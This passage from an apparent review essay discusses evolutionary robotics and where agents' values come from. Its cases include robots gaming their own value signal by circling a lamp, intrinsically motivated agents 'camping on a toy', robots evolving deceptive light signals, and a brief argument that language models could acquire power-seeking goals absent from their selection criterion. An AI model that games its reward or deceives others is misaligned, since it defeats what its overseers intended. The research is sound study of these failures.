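A more radical approach is to stop scoring behaviour altogether. In *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour*, Pichler and Cañamero put simulated agents in a world with food and obstacles, where moving, having a larger body and running a larger network all used energy. One output of each agent's network controlled how much energy the agent moved from its own store to a separate store for reproduction. When the second store reached a threshold, a mutated copy of the agent appeared nearby and competed with its parent for food.

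The agents evolved several behaviours that no formula specified. They explored, circled in on food and turned on the spot in the middle of it, and usually invested in reproduction when food was present. Some chased agents whose full reproduction stores gave off a strong energy signal, and stopped when the other agent reproduced and its signal dropped.

The agents' average age fell during the run that Pichler and Cañamero describe in most detail. They suggest that agents that reproduced quickly and died young may have had an advantage. If so, this kind of selection can favour the opposite of what Barandiaran's energy score favours, because an agent that gives energy to its offspring has less left for itself. Pichler and Cañamero acknowledge that they had to write a rule for which agents reproduce.

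Robots can apply such a rule without a central program. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) reviews methods in which robots evolve while they work, by exchanging genomes, which the paper calls mating. It points out that genomes still compete to spread even when nobody has defined an objective.

The mEDEA algorithm reduces this to a few steps. Each robot runs one genome for a fixed period, continuously broadcasting it to any robot within a short range and storing the genomes it receives. At the end of the period it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it slightly and starts again. A robot that has received nothing stops and waits for a genome to arrive.

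Although each robot chooses at random, some genomes spread faster than others. If a genome reaches n robots, and each of them picks one of m stored genomes, it will average n/m copies in the next generation. With m = 6, a genome that reaches 12 robots averages two copies, and one that reaches three averages half a copy. The rule therefore favours robots that meet many others. Finding food matters only because a robot without energy can't move or broadcast.

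An experiment with mEDEA tested this on 100 simulated robots. For the first 75 generations the robots needed no food. After that, each robot had to find about four pieces of food per generation to replace the energy it used. The number of active robots dropped sharply and then recovered, and only 3 of 100 runs ended in extinction. The robots gathered roughly as much energy as they used. A second experiment checked whether the genomes had improved by putting genomes from different generations into the same arena without mutation. Later genomes usually spread to more robots than earlier ones.

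A second experiment shows more clearly that the exchange rule rewards meeting other robots. The designers added a "sun" that gave the robots no energy or other direct benefit. The robots could sense its direction and distance, and it moved to the other end of the arena every 50 generations. In 85% of runs with larger populations, all the robots ended up heading for the sun. It was useful as a meeting place, where a robot would find others to receive its genome. In some runs the robots gathered at the opposite end instead, which worked for the same reason.

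The designers then repeated the experiment with up to 20 real e-pucks. A camera system gave the robots the sun's position, and a wireless network imitated short-range radio. In the run they analysed in detail, which used 19 robots, a tendency to approach the sun appeared early but collapsed after about seven minutes, leaving only eight robots active. The tendency then returned, and all 19 robots became active, most near the sun. When the designers moved the sun, the number of active robots fell to 14, then recovered to 18. The other seven runs were broadly similar, with periods when the robots shared a strategy and periods when they didn't.

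The experimenter also chooses the radio range within which robots exchange genomes. In a group of 20 robots, no more than 17 were active at once with a range of 10 cm, while a range of 20 cm regularly kept all 20 active. A longer range makes it easier for a robot to spread its genome without travelling, so this choice partly determines how much a robot gains from approaching others.

### Rewarding varied sensations

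It is also possible to drop the task but keep a score that the robot can compute from its own body. Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, call this self-driven fitness. Their "curiosity" score measures how varied a robot's sensor readings and motor commands are during a trial. The program groups similar combinations of readings and commands into states, counts the number of time steps nᵢ spent in each state i, and computes the entropy

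F = −Σᵢ (nᵢ/T) log(nᵢ/T)

where T is the number of steps in the trial. A robot that stays in one state scores 0. One that divides its time equally between two states scores log 2, or about 0.7, and one that does so among 100 states scores about 4.6. A robot that stood still facing a lamp, which could get full marks for light-sensor activation, would get nothing here.

A second score, "discovery", adds the robot's counts to those it inherited from its ancestors. Later robots therefore score more for visiting states that their ancestors rarely or never visited.

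Delarboulas and colleagues tried both scores in Lehman and Stanley's mazes and measured how much of the floor the robots covered. When they counted every robot that evolved in the medium maze, the curiosity robots visited 55% of the squares at least ten times, compared with 49% for novelty search. But among only the 100 best robots, novelty search led by 21% to 13%. Floreano and Mondada's older score, which rewards moving fast and straight while avoiding walls, also beat novelty search when every robot was counted. This makes it hard to attribute the exploration to the lack of a goal.

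The robots' paths reflected what their sensors could detect. Curiosity robots stayed near the walls, because open floor always gave the same readings. In an empty room they would have had nothing to explore, and with a single touch sensor they could have distinguished only two situations. Delarboulas and colleagues add that a robot could score well by dancing in front of a wall, since repeating a varied routine gives high entropy. The discovery score is less vulnerable to this, because a routine scores lower once earlier generations have used it.

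The experimenter also decides how similar two readings must be to count as the same state. If this requirement is too strict, almost every moment is a new state and all robots score about log T. If it is too loose, every moment is the same state and all robots score 0.

### Rewards without a task, and how they fail

Similar scores can guide learning within a lifetime. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from September 2026, reviews rewards that an agent computes only from its own observations. One of them is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. In a simplified form, the reward is

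I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the current state, A is the action, and S′ is the next state. The first term is high when many different things could happen next, and the second is low when the agent's action determines which of them happens.

In an open grid where an agent can move in four directions, choosing equally among them gives 2 bits. A switch that the agent can turn to any of ten settings gives 3.3 bits. An agent that maximises this reward may therefore spend its life playing with the switch. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and lists several related failures:

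- An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching random noise, because it never becomes predictable. Rewarding improvement in prediction avoids this particular trap.
- Two agents can earn high empowerment by sending each other arbitrary messages and replying predictably, without ever doing anything useful together.
- An agent rewarded for learning distinguishable skills can move a short way in slightly different directions and never leave the area where it started.
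- Empowerment measured one step ahead can miss actions that matter only in combination. If the outcome depends on whether two successive actions match, neither action has any measurable effect alone.

Belikov doubts that a better reward can prevent camping and proposes changing the environment instead. An agent low on energy would move more weakly and less predictably, so it would lose control over what happens next. An agent that seeks control would then have a reason to look for food, even without a reward for finding it. The experiments would include a toy, a source of noise, prey that tries to escape and a channel for messages between predators. In some versions, low energy would not affect movement, to test whether the agents hunt because they need energy.

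Belikov had not reported results from these experiments. Even if they work, the agents may go back to the toy after each meal, since Belikov expects them to forage, play, return to base and repeat. The experimenter would also have to decide how quickly a hungry agent loses control, much as Barandiaran had to balance food against the energy needed to stay alive.

### More varied behaviour or richer values

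None of these methods needs a stated target. Working without one turned near-certain failure into near-certain success in the hard maze, and in the sun experiment it produced a preference that nobody had specified. But researchers still chose the world, the body and its sensors in every case, and each method needed at least one further choice, such as a descriptor, a mating rule or a way of grouping sensations.

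A robot with a richer value system would regulate its behaviour by several needs or relations, and could come to value new things during its lifetime. Novelty search rewards new behaviour, but that alone doesn't produce such a system. The evolutionary program keeps the archive of past behaviours, and the robot never has access to it. Although Lehman and Stanley's search explored widely, its successful robots typically drove straight through the maze, as did robots evolved for closeness to the goal, and showed no sign of valuing exploration.

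The methods based on survival and reproduction come closer. Some mEDEA robots drove towards food only under certain conditions, for example choosing areas with few obstacles when their energy was low. Pichler and Cañamero's agents balanced feeding, avoiding damage and reproducing. Both cases involve several needs. However, Pichler and Cañamero based their account mainly on watching the agents and had not yet worked out how the networks produced the behaviour.

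Neither kind of agent could learn to value something new. Pichler and Cañamero's agents kept the same connection strengths all their lives, and a mEDEA robot changed its strengths only when it loaded another genome. When the e-pucks followed the sun to its new position, the genes linking the sun's direction to their steering stayed much the same. Lehman and Stanley mention two other studies that found behavioural novelty useful for evolving networks that learn during their lifetimes. Such networks could in principle acquire new preferences, but being able to learn doesn't guarantee that they will.

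## Does an evolved robot value what it was selected for?

A robot that learns during its lifetime needs some criterion for deciding which changes to keep. The evolutionary program uses a fitness score, but the robot never receives it. Some researchers have proposed that evolution can build a substitute into the robot, in the form of a neural module that steers its learning with a signal that rises when the robot is doing well. If this works, an evolved robot could come to value roughly what selection rewarded in its ancestors.

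### The case for a value module

The best-known account of value systems comes from Edelman, whose theory of neuronal group selection treats learning as a kind of natural selection inside the brain. An animal makes varied movements, a value system responds to the results, and the connections involved in successful movements grow stronger. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier promoted the idea for robots in their 1999 book *Understanding Intelligence*, arguing that an autonomous agent needs a way to judge what is good for it and that a value system provides one.

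In its simplest form, the learning rule is

Δw = V · η · zᵢ · zⱼ

Here Δw is the change in the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, zᵢ and zⱼ are their outputs, η is a learning rate and V is the value signal. With η = 0.1 and outputs of 0.8 and 0.5, a signal of V = 1 strengthens the connection by 0.04, and V = −1 weakens it by 0.04. If V or either output is 0, the connection doesn't change. V comes from a separate module and is the same for every connection that can learn. Di Paolo's robot with swapped sensors used a similar rule, but in place of V it had a factor that depended only on the receiving neuron's activity.

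In Edelman's reaching example, V might be 1 whenever the hand is close to its target. The animal moves its arm about, the hand sometimes nears the target, and the connections active at those moments grow stronger, so the animal doesn't have to inherit instructions for moving its arm. The same module works for a long arm or a short one, whereas an inherited motor program would have to match the body.

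Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, give a more general reason for inheriting some form of evaluation. If learning changes an animal's behaviour, something has to evaluate the changes. If the animal learned how to evaluate them, something must have guided that learning too, and so on. At least one way of evaluating must therefore be innate. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't require a separate module for evaluation, since the normal range of neural activity in Di Paolo's robot would also count as an innate evaluation.

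Some evidence suggests that real brains have modules. Groups of cells in the brain stem and limbic system respond to important events and influence how connections in the cortex change. Models suggest that such a system could also learn to respond to new things. Wu's *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling* describes a 1994 model by Karl Friston, Edelman and three colleagues in which connections into the value system could change. The model learned conditioned reflexes markedly faster with such a connection intact than with it cut.

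Engineers also like modules because they can swap one for another. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, gave a Lego robot the same basic learning program with different value systems. These rewarded novelty, moderate novelty or competence, and random exploration served as a comparison. The robot explored differently depending on the value system.

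### Rutkowska's doubts

The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska accepted that value modules could work in particular cases, but doubted that they could explain flexible behaviour in general. A module with fixed criteria can evaluate only the situations those criteria cover, and it stops working if its inputs fail. Pfeifer and Scheier acknowledged that a very specific value system, such as one for bringing the hand to a target, leaves little room for new behaviour, while a very general one gives the agent too little guidance.

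Rutkowska also asked whether a value system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine". Such a system was supposed to explain how an animal judges what is good for it, but this leaves unexplained how the system itself makes that judgement. She described the reply that evolution put it there as buck-passing.

Other researchers had already shown that learning doesn't require a separate mechanism. Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer, and later Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Inman Harvey, evolved networks that could learn even though their connections never changed, because their internal states carried the effects of past events. Rohde and Di Paolo point out that this doesn't rule out value modules in real brains. They therefore evolved a value signal to find out what it responded to and whether a robot could learn from it.

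### A robot that estimates its own success

The light-seeking robot had two on-off light sensors. Besides approaching lamps, it had to produce a signal, E, that tracked how close it was to the current lamp. E came from an extra output neuron with no outgoing connections to the rest of the network, so it couldn't affect the robot's behaviour.

The population was 30 networks, and the best third became parents in each generation. In a trial of 3,000 to 4,000 time steps, the robot faced four to six lamps, one after another. Each trial began with a dark period of random length. Without it, a robot might have scored well by letting E rise along the same curve in every trial.

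The fitness function was

F = FD · FE + 0.001 · FD

FD is the light-seeking score, which rewards proximity and penalises constant turning. FE measures how well the signal, E, tracks the robot's closeness to the lamp. It is the square root of the product of two fractions. The first is the fraction of squared error that E removes compared with a constant equal to the trial's average closeness. The second is the fraction that changes in E remove when matched to changes in closeness, compared with a prediction of no change. If the first fraction is three-quarters and the second is half, FE is √(0.75 × 0.5), or about 0.61. A signal that never changes scores 0.

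A robot with FD = 0.6 and a useless signal (FE = 0) scores only 0.0006. With the same light-seeking and FE = 0.5, it would score 0.3006, about 500 times as much. The small second term is there to avoid the bootstrap problem by rewarding better light-seeking even while every signal is useless.

Once some signals become informative, the first term dominates. A poor light-seeker with a barely informative signal (FD = 0.3, FE = 0.01) scores 0.0033, while an excellent light-seeker with a useless signal (FD = 0.9, FE = 0) scores only 0.0009.

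In the robot that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed, the signal had three levels:

| Sensors detecting the lamp | E | When this mostly happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither, or only the right | About 0 | Before the robot has located the lamp |
| Both | About 0.5 | During nearly straight stretches of the approach |
| Only the left | About 0.8 | While the robot circles the lamp |

"Left eye good, right eye bad" works as a measure of distance only because this robot keeps the lamp in its left sensor's view throughout the approach and then circles anticlockwise. If a robot with the same signal neuron circled clockwise, with only its right sensor detecting the lamp, E would be about 0 when the robot was closest to the lamp.

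The signal can also rise fairly smoothly, even though it has only three levels. As the robot approaches, the lamp repeatedly leaves the right sensor's view, and the straight stretches get shorter as the robot gets closer. E averages 0.56 if both sensors detect the lamp 80% of the time and only the left detects it otherwise, and the average rises to 0.74 if both detect it only 20% of the time.

When the lamp moved for the last time in the trial, it happened to land in the left sensor's view, so the signal E was high although the closeness measure had dropped to 0. FE counted this as an error. Rohde and Di Paolo call the high signal justified optimism, because the robot was about to reach the lamp, and they consider the signal a better measure of performance than their own. This is generous, because the neuron responds the same way to any lamp on the left, however far away.

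Such disagreements were one of the main difficulties in designing the experiment. Even after Rohde and Di Paolo had refined FE at length, selection sometimes replaced solutions they considered good with less sophisticated ones, because selection depended only on the formula, which didn't fully capture what they meant by a good estimate.

### Training on the signal

Rohde and Di Paolo then tested whether the signal could guide learning. They left the signal neuron unchanged and evolved only the strengths of the three connections from the robot's sensors to its motors. They now scored each robot by E, so a robot did well if its signal was high. Evolution stood in for the selection that, in Edelman's theory, happens within a single brain.

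The robot's light-seeking quickly deteriorated, although the connections changed very little. After 50 generations of training on its own signal, the robot avoided the lamp by driving around it in a large circle.

A rough calculation shows why training on E could favour this. Suppose the original robot spends 5% of a trial searching (E = 0), 20% approaching the lamp (average E = 0.6) and 75% circling close to it (E = 0.8). Its average E is 0.72. A robot that immediately starts driving in a wide circle with the lamp on its left can average nearly 0.8 without ever reaching the lamp.

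At first, a high signal meant the robot was near the lamp, but after training it meant only that the lamp was on the robot's left. Di Paolo and colleagues later used this semantic drift as an argument against built-in values.

The original robot approached lamps because selection had shaped the connections to its motors. It valued what it was selected for in the ordinary sense that it treated light as something to approach. But its signal did not contribute to this preference, which disappeared when the signal became the criterion for learning.

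Rohde and Di Paolo then allowed the signal neuron to connect to the rest of the network. Most often, the neuron developed a connection to itself, which improved the estimate but didn't help the robot seek light. But in some networks, light-seeking depended on the neuron. It passed on an inverted version of the right sensor's reading, which helped the robot turn left when the lamp went out of that sensor's view.

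This is a warning for anyone looking for value systems in brains. The neuron only relayed information from one sensor, but its activity rose with success, and removing it ruined the robot's performance. To a researcher recording from it, those two findings would suggest a value system.

### Better estimates when behaviour stays fixed

Robots that evolved both to seek light and to judge their performance were clearly worse at seeking light than robots that evolved only to seek it. Rohde and Di Paolo first suspected a trade-off between finding lamps quickly and judging performance well. To test this, they started with successful light-seekers and then evolved the performance signal. The light-seeking behaviour stayed fixed in one condition and continued to evolve in the other.

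The researchers expected the second condition to do better, because the robots could adjust their behaviour to make closeness easier to estimate. Instead, robots with fixed behaviour scored higher on average for both light-seeking and estimation.

This result shows that good light-seeking and good estimation are compatible, so a trade-off between them can't explain it. When behaviour continued to evolve, good solutions appeared but repeatedly deteriorated. Rohde and Di Paolo concluded that the estimate was very sensitive to small changes in behaviour, which would also explain why training on the signal went wrong so quickly. One of the original light-seekers was an exception. Its strategy didn't seem to allow good estimates, so evolving only the signal could not help it much.

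The signal was most accurate when behaviour stayed the same. This fits poorly with the idea of a value module that guides learning, because learning is supposed to change behaviour.

### How far one robot generalises

Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms. If the value signal depends on the agent's behaviour, its meaning will drift as the agent learns from it, and avoiding that dependence requires the module that produces the signal to be rigid and cut off from the rest of the agent.

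This is a lot to conclude from such a simple robot. They chose to analyse it partly for its simplicity, although its way of estimating closeness was the one that evolved most often. They also tested learning by selection among different connection strengths, not the rule Δw = V · η · zᵢ · zⱼ. As they acknowledge, the robot didn't need to learn anything during its lifetime to seek light.

Selection required each robot's signal to be accurate only for that robot's own behaviour. The signal never had to distinguish good light-seeking from bad, and no robot had benefited from learning from it. If the score had measured how well robots sought light after learning from their signals, selection would probably have eliminated "left eye good", because it led robots to avoid the lamp.

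Better inputs could also prevent drift. The taste sensor in Barandiaran's foragers output 1 on good food regardless of how the agent had reached it, so learning a new route would not change what the reading meant.

Di Paolo and colleagues grant that rigidly wired value modules can work in robots with a limited range of behaviour, and cite a 1995 robot by Paul Verschure, Edelman and others. But they doubt that a living body could keep such wiring fixed while constantly replacing its own material. This doubt seems more convincing for complicated judgements than for simple ones, since sugar keeps tasting sweet to most people all their lives. Rohde and Di Paolo add that a rigid module can't create new values. But it could help an agent learn to value whatever predicts the module's signal, as in the 1994 model by Friston and colleagues.

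The experiment is good evidence that a signal can track success without being a suitable guide for learning. It leaves open whether evolution can produce a signal that is suitable for guiding learning.

### Inheriting a reward instead of a behaviour

Other researchers have evolved the evaluation itself and judged it by how well agents do when they learn from it. An early example is *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992). According to Batali and Grundy, each agent inherited two neural networks. One produced actions, and the other evaluated the results and trained the first. The evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these also determined which agents died and which reproduced.

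Even with such direct information about fitness, the evaluation could become badly wrong. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues quote Ackley and Littman's explanation that a well-adapted action network had "shielded" a poorly adapted learning network from selection. If agents are born good at evading carnivores, they don't need to learn it. Mutations can then spoil the part of the evaluation that would have taught them, without reducing fitness. An evolved agent can therefore do what its ancestors were selected for while its evaluation network assigns high value to something else.

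Batali and Grundy made evaluation more difficult by giving agents no obvious measure of health. In one of their worlds, each of the 16 possible states was a row of four binary digits, and each of four actions flipped one digit. Fitness rose by 1 in a state with exactly two 1s, fell by 1 in a state with more, and didn't change in a state with fewer. Because every action changed a digit, an agent could not stay in a good state, and the best it could do was alternate between states with one 1 and states with two, for an average of 0.5 per step.

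In some of the experimental worlds, agents evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour. These evaluations were also systematically distorted. The distortions often helped by making important features of the world easier to learn, so the most accurate evaluation was not necessarily the most useful.

Damoulas and colleagues compared inheriting a reward with inheriting a behaviour. Their simulated agents had one or two internal drives, such as energy, that declined over time. Each action could raise a drive, lower it or leave it unchanged. Some agents inherited a reward function and used it to learn which actions to choose. Others inherited the values of the actions directly and did not learn.

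In a stable world with one drive, agents that inherited rewards and agents that inherited action values could both achieve a perfect score. The researchers then reversed the effects of the actions every generation, so that an action that had raised a drive now lowered it. Only the agents that inherited rewards could adapt. Even when the reversal came once every 600 generations, the scores of agents that inherited action values dropped sharply each time.

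However, the comparison favoured learning, because agents practised for at least 10,000 learning episodes before the experimenters scored them, so mistakes during practice did not lower their scores. If a wrong choice could kill an agent, inherited behaviour would have a greater advantage, at least in a stable world.

### The best reward can differ from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when an agent learns from it. In symbols,

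r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], with W ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), W⟩

To evaluate a reward function r, the experimenter draws a world W from the range of possible worlds P and lets an agent A spend its life there, learning from r. This produces a life history h, with fitness F(h). The experimenter repeats this over many lives and averages the fitness. The best reward, r*, is the one in the set R of possible rewards with the highest average fitness, and it doesn't have to resemble F.

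In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The locations varied between worlds but stayed the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps. Eating satisfied the agent's hunger for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

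The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent was nearly always hungry. Being thirsty as well as hungry lowered its reward by a further 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only function penalized thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Agents with some other reward functions avoided thirst far more of the time but did not eat enough. Although the experimenters measured success only by eating, the most successful agents also had an inborn preference for not being thirsty.

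An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink, but it would have to discover that drinking allowed it to eat later, after a walk to the food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a long enough life, a stable world and a suitable learning method could learn the best behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward. An inborn dislike of thirst is useful because the agent's life is short, so the best reward depends partly on how long the agent lives.

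The best reward also depends on the environment. In another experiment, agents had to open a closed box and eat the food in the next step, before it escaped. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward encouraged hungry agents to open boxes in both conditions. In the first, a half-open box was worth 0.1 or 0.2 to a hungry agent. In the second, it was worth −0.01, which was still better than the −0.05 for other hungry states. Agents in the second condition spent the first half of their lives playing with empty boxes, so they were ready when food appeared.

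The largest effect occurred in an agent with a limited view of its world. A worm lay at the end of one of three short corridors, and the agent could see it only from there. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
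| --- | --- |
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus doing things it had not done recently | 408.7 |

An agent that valued only what the experimenters measured did far worse than one that valued nothing. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to actions the agent had not taken recently as to eating. This made the agent explore systematically, which compensated for its poor planning.

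Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. If people fully understood how the world worked, it would be best for evolution to make them want as many descendants as possible. Since their understanding is incomplete, it helps if they also want things like food and sex.

These experiments are strong evidence that selection for one thing can favour agents that value another. But the researchers searched possible rewards directly, without simulating evolution, and chose which features a reward could depend on. An aversion to thirst could appear only because they had allowed thirst to affect reward. The hunger and thirst readings also kept the same meaning whatever the agent did, so the semantic drift in Rohde and Di Paolo's robot could not occur.

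### Recent work on the origin of values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in describing animals' values as stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The stand-in can fail, since some poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but Heylighen expects selection to eliminate animals that make such mistakes systematically. On this account, evolution has added many partly independent values over time, and nothing combines them into a single score.

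However, the experiments suggest that systematic differences between what an agent values and what makes it fit can persist if they help it learn. The agent that strongly preferred doing something new systematically misjudged what added to its fitness, but it ate far more than the agent that judged this correctly.

Heylighen also applies the theory to large language models. He argues that nothing in their training would give them a desire for power, because they don't maintain themselves as organisms do and people select them for usefulness. The thirst experiment gives a reason for caution, since drinking never added to fitness, but the best reward still encouraged it because it made eating possible. A goal can therefore become part of an agent's values even when it is missing from the selection criterion.

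*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues that attributing rewards to evolution only postpones the question of where they come from. Some theories derive rewards from the body's needs. For example, *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) discusses proposals that animals track their current and desired internal states. But such theories usually attribute the desired states to evolution, which requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves.

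Hamidi and Deacon look for the starting point in chemistry. In their model, one process produces catalysts and another forms a container around them. Either process would soon exhaust itself alone, but each maintains the conditions the other needs. They regard the result as a minimal agent because it can succeed or fail at keeping itself going. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how a similar process could work in a brain.

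They also argue that a single reward can't represent every goal. Suppose an animal can forage, which brings in 10 units of food with a 10% risk of death, or stay at home, with no food and no risk. If its average risk must not exceed 5%, its best option is to forage half the time, for an average of 5 units. No fixed reward for food and penalty for risk can make this mixture better than both always foraging and always staying at home, because its expected reward is halfway between theirs.

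Ashby's essential variables have limits of this kind, which a score that adds up good and bad moments can't fully represent. Barandiaran's energy score had a similar weakness, since a long period with plenty of energy could make up for a period below zero.

If an evolved robot inherits a reward function, it does so because learning from that reward led to high fitness, and the experimenter decided what counted as fitness.

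## Does scoring robots together produce values that solo scoring misses?

Scoring a robot only on its own success can reward it for following another robot to food, but doesn't directly reward it for showing another robot where the food is. Scoring robots together can reward both behaviors. It is harder to tell whether the robots that evolve value each other or only what they get from each other.

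### Who gets the credit

When robots succeed together, the experimenter has to decide which genomes to copy. There are three common arrangements:

- In a cloned team, all the robots have the same genome and the program scores the team as one. It doesn't matter which robot did the work, because they all pass on the same genome. Montes-Gonzalez scored pairs of e-pucks this way.
- In a mixed team, robots with different genomes come from one population. The program may score them separately or give them all the team's score. A shared score also rewards robots that contributed nothing, so each robot needs trials with many partners.
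- In cooperative coevolution, each role has its own population. The program tests a candidate for one role with members of the other populations, known as collaborators, and gives it the average or the highest of the joint scores. Candidates for different roles never compete with each other.

Suppose that signalling lowers a robot's score by 2 points and raises its partner's by 5. If two clones both signal, each gains 3 points, so their genome spreads. In a mixed team with separate scores, signallers lose 2 points and silent robots don't, so signalling disappears. If each robot instead receives the pair's average score, a signaller adds 1.5 points to that average in every pair it joins. A silent robot gets those points only when its partner signals, so over many partners signallers average 1.5 points more. Signallers have the same advantage in cooperative coevolution.

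This calculation assumes that a signal is worth the same with every partner. But a signal is useless when the partner doesn't respond to it, so averaging over many partners can favour the wrong behaviour.

### The climbing game

Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, use a game that Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the same payoff:

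| First agent's choice | Second plays a | Second plays b | Second plays c | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best joint payoff is 11, but against random partners the first agent averages worst with a and best with c. The second agent averages −6.3 with a, −7.7 with b and 3.7 with c, so it also does best with c. Both populations therefore drift towards c and a joint payoff of 5.

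Getting from there to 11 is difficult. If partners play only a or c, a earns more on average than c only when more than about 31% of them play a, and selection has been removing those partners. Even b, which earns 6 against c, does better than c only when fewer than about 3% of partners still play a. If mutation is rare enough, the populations may eventually move to b and a payoff of 7. They then get stuck, because an agent that switches to a alone lowers the payoff to −30.

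Wiegand named this problem relative overgeneralization. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the winners as jacks-of-all-trades, which do reasonably well with the average collaborator but may not be the best match for the best collaborator.

One remedy is to score each candidate by its best result instead of its average. Action a then scores 11, b scores 7 and c scores 5, if each has met the right partner. A candidate tested with one random partner has a one-in-three chance of meeting one that plays a, but with five partners the chance is 87%. Panait and colleagues therefore recommend testing with many partners early on, ignoring the poor results, and using fewer partners as the populations settle.

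The test problem had two good solutions. One was worth 950 and tolerated large errors by either agent, while the other was worth 1,050 but needed precise coordination. When each candidate was scored with one collaborator, the average result over 250 runs was 960, so most runs must have ended near the easier solution. With ten collaborators at first and two later, the average was 1,047.

Scoring by the best result can also reward luck. In one version of the climbing game, two agents that both play b receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, an average of only 7, but a single 14 makes b look better than a. A learning method that became less lenient over time still found the best pair of actions in about 93% of runs.

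The bias matters for values because joint scoring might add behaviours that succeed only with a well-matched partner, and the bias works against them. Even when a joint score rewards such behaviour heavily, evolution can still produce robots whose behaviour works acceptably with any partner. Panait and colleagues note that some problems call for this robustness, as when a robot has to work with whichever partner is available.

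### Honest and deceptive colonies

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, kept the task the same and varied who got the credit. Ten simulated robots foraged for a minute at a time in a three-metre arena with one food source and one poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds on the food and lost one for every 50 on the poison.

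Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The light used no energy, but a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its own place there, because only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

Colonies consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The program selected either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. Each of the four combinations ran 20 times for 500 generations. In separate comparison runs, the experimenters disabled the blue lights.

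| Colony | Selection | How robots used the light | Foraging compared with no lights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or poison, but poison signals were rarer | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or poison, but poison signals were rarer | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Far from food | Worse |

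In the last combination, robots tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, yet in 17 of them they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved first. Early robots switched their lights on at random, and since robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Once robots had evolved to approach blue light, a robot could reduce competition at the food by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction weakened during the last 200 generations, as expected if the signals had become misleading.

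The clones selected by colony faced something like the climbing game. Signalling at the food led to an average performance of 260, compared with 197 for signalling at the poison. But none of their runs that had settled on poison signals switched during the last 200 generations, because changing only the signal or only the response would have stopped the communication from working. In the two middle combinations, robots signalled only about a fifth of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82% for clones selected by colony. These robots had less to lose by changing, and four of their runs switched to food signals.

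These results are good evidence that credit assignment affects how robots treat each other. Unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved to approach each other's lights, so solo scoring can make others matter as sources of information. Helpful signals evolved only when a robot's genome could benefit from the success of others. A joint score made this possible, but clones selected as individuals also evolved helpful signals, because the robots they helped carried the same genome.

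Floreano and Keller describe a similar result with robots that pushed tokens to a wall. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it. A large token needed at least two robots and earned one point for each of the ten robots in the group. Unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, which were easier to push and worth just as much to the individual, while clones mostly pushed large ones. When there were only large tokens, cooperation evolved in all 20 runs.

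### Communication without a channel

Giving robots a light that can only be used for signalling builds part of the solution into the experiment. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn instead gave simulated Kheperas only wheels and proximity sensors with a range of just under 5 cm. Two robots had ten seconds to move at least 25 cm together without colliding or leaving each other's sensor range, and neither could sense which way the other was facing.

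These teams were mixed and shared a score. Each robot had 90 trials, each with a different partner, and its fitness was its average score. In 27 of 30 runs, the robots learned to do the task almost perfectly, with one leading and the other following, although the set-up did not assign these roles.

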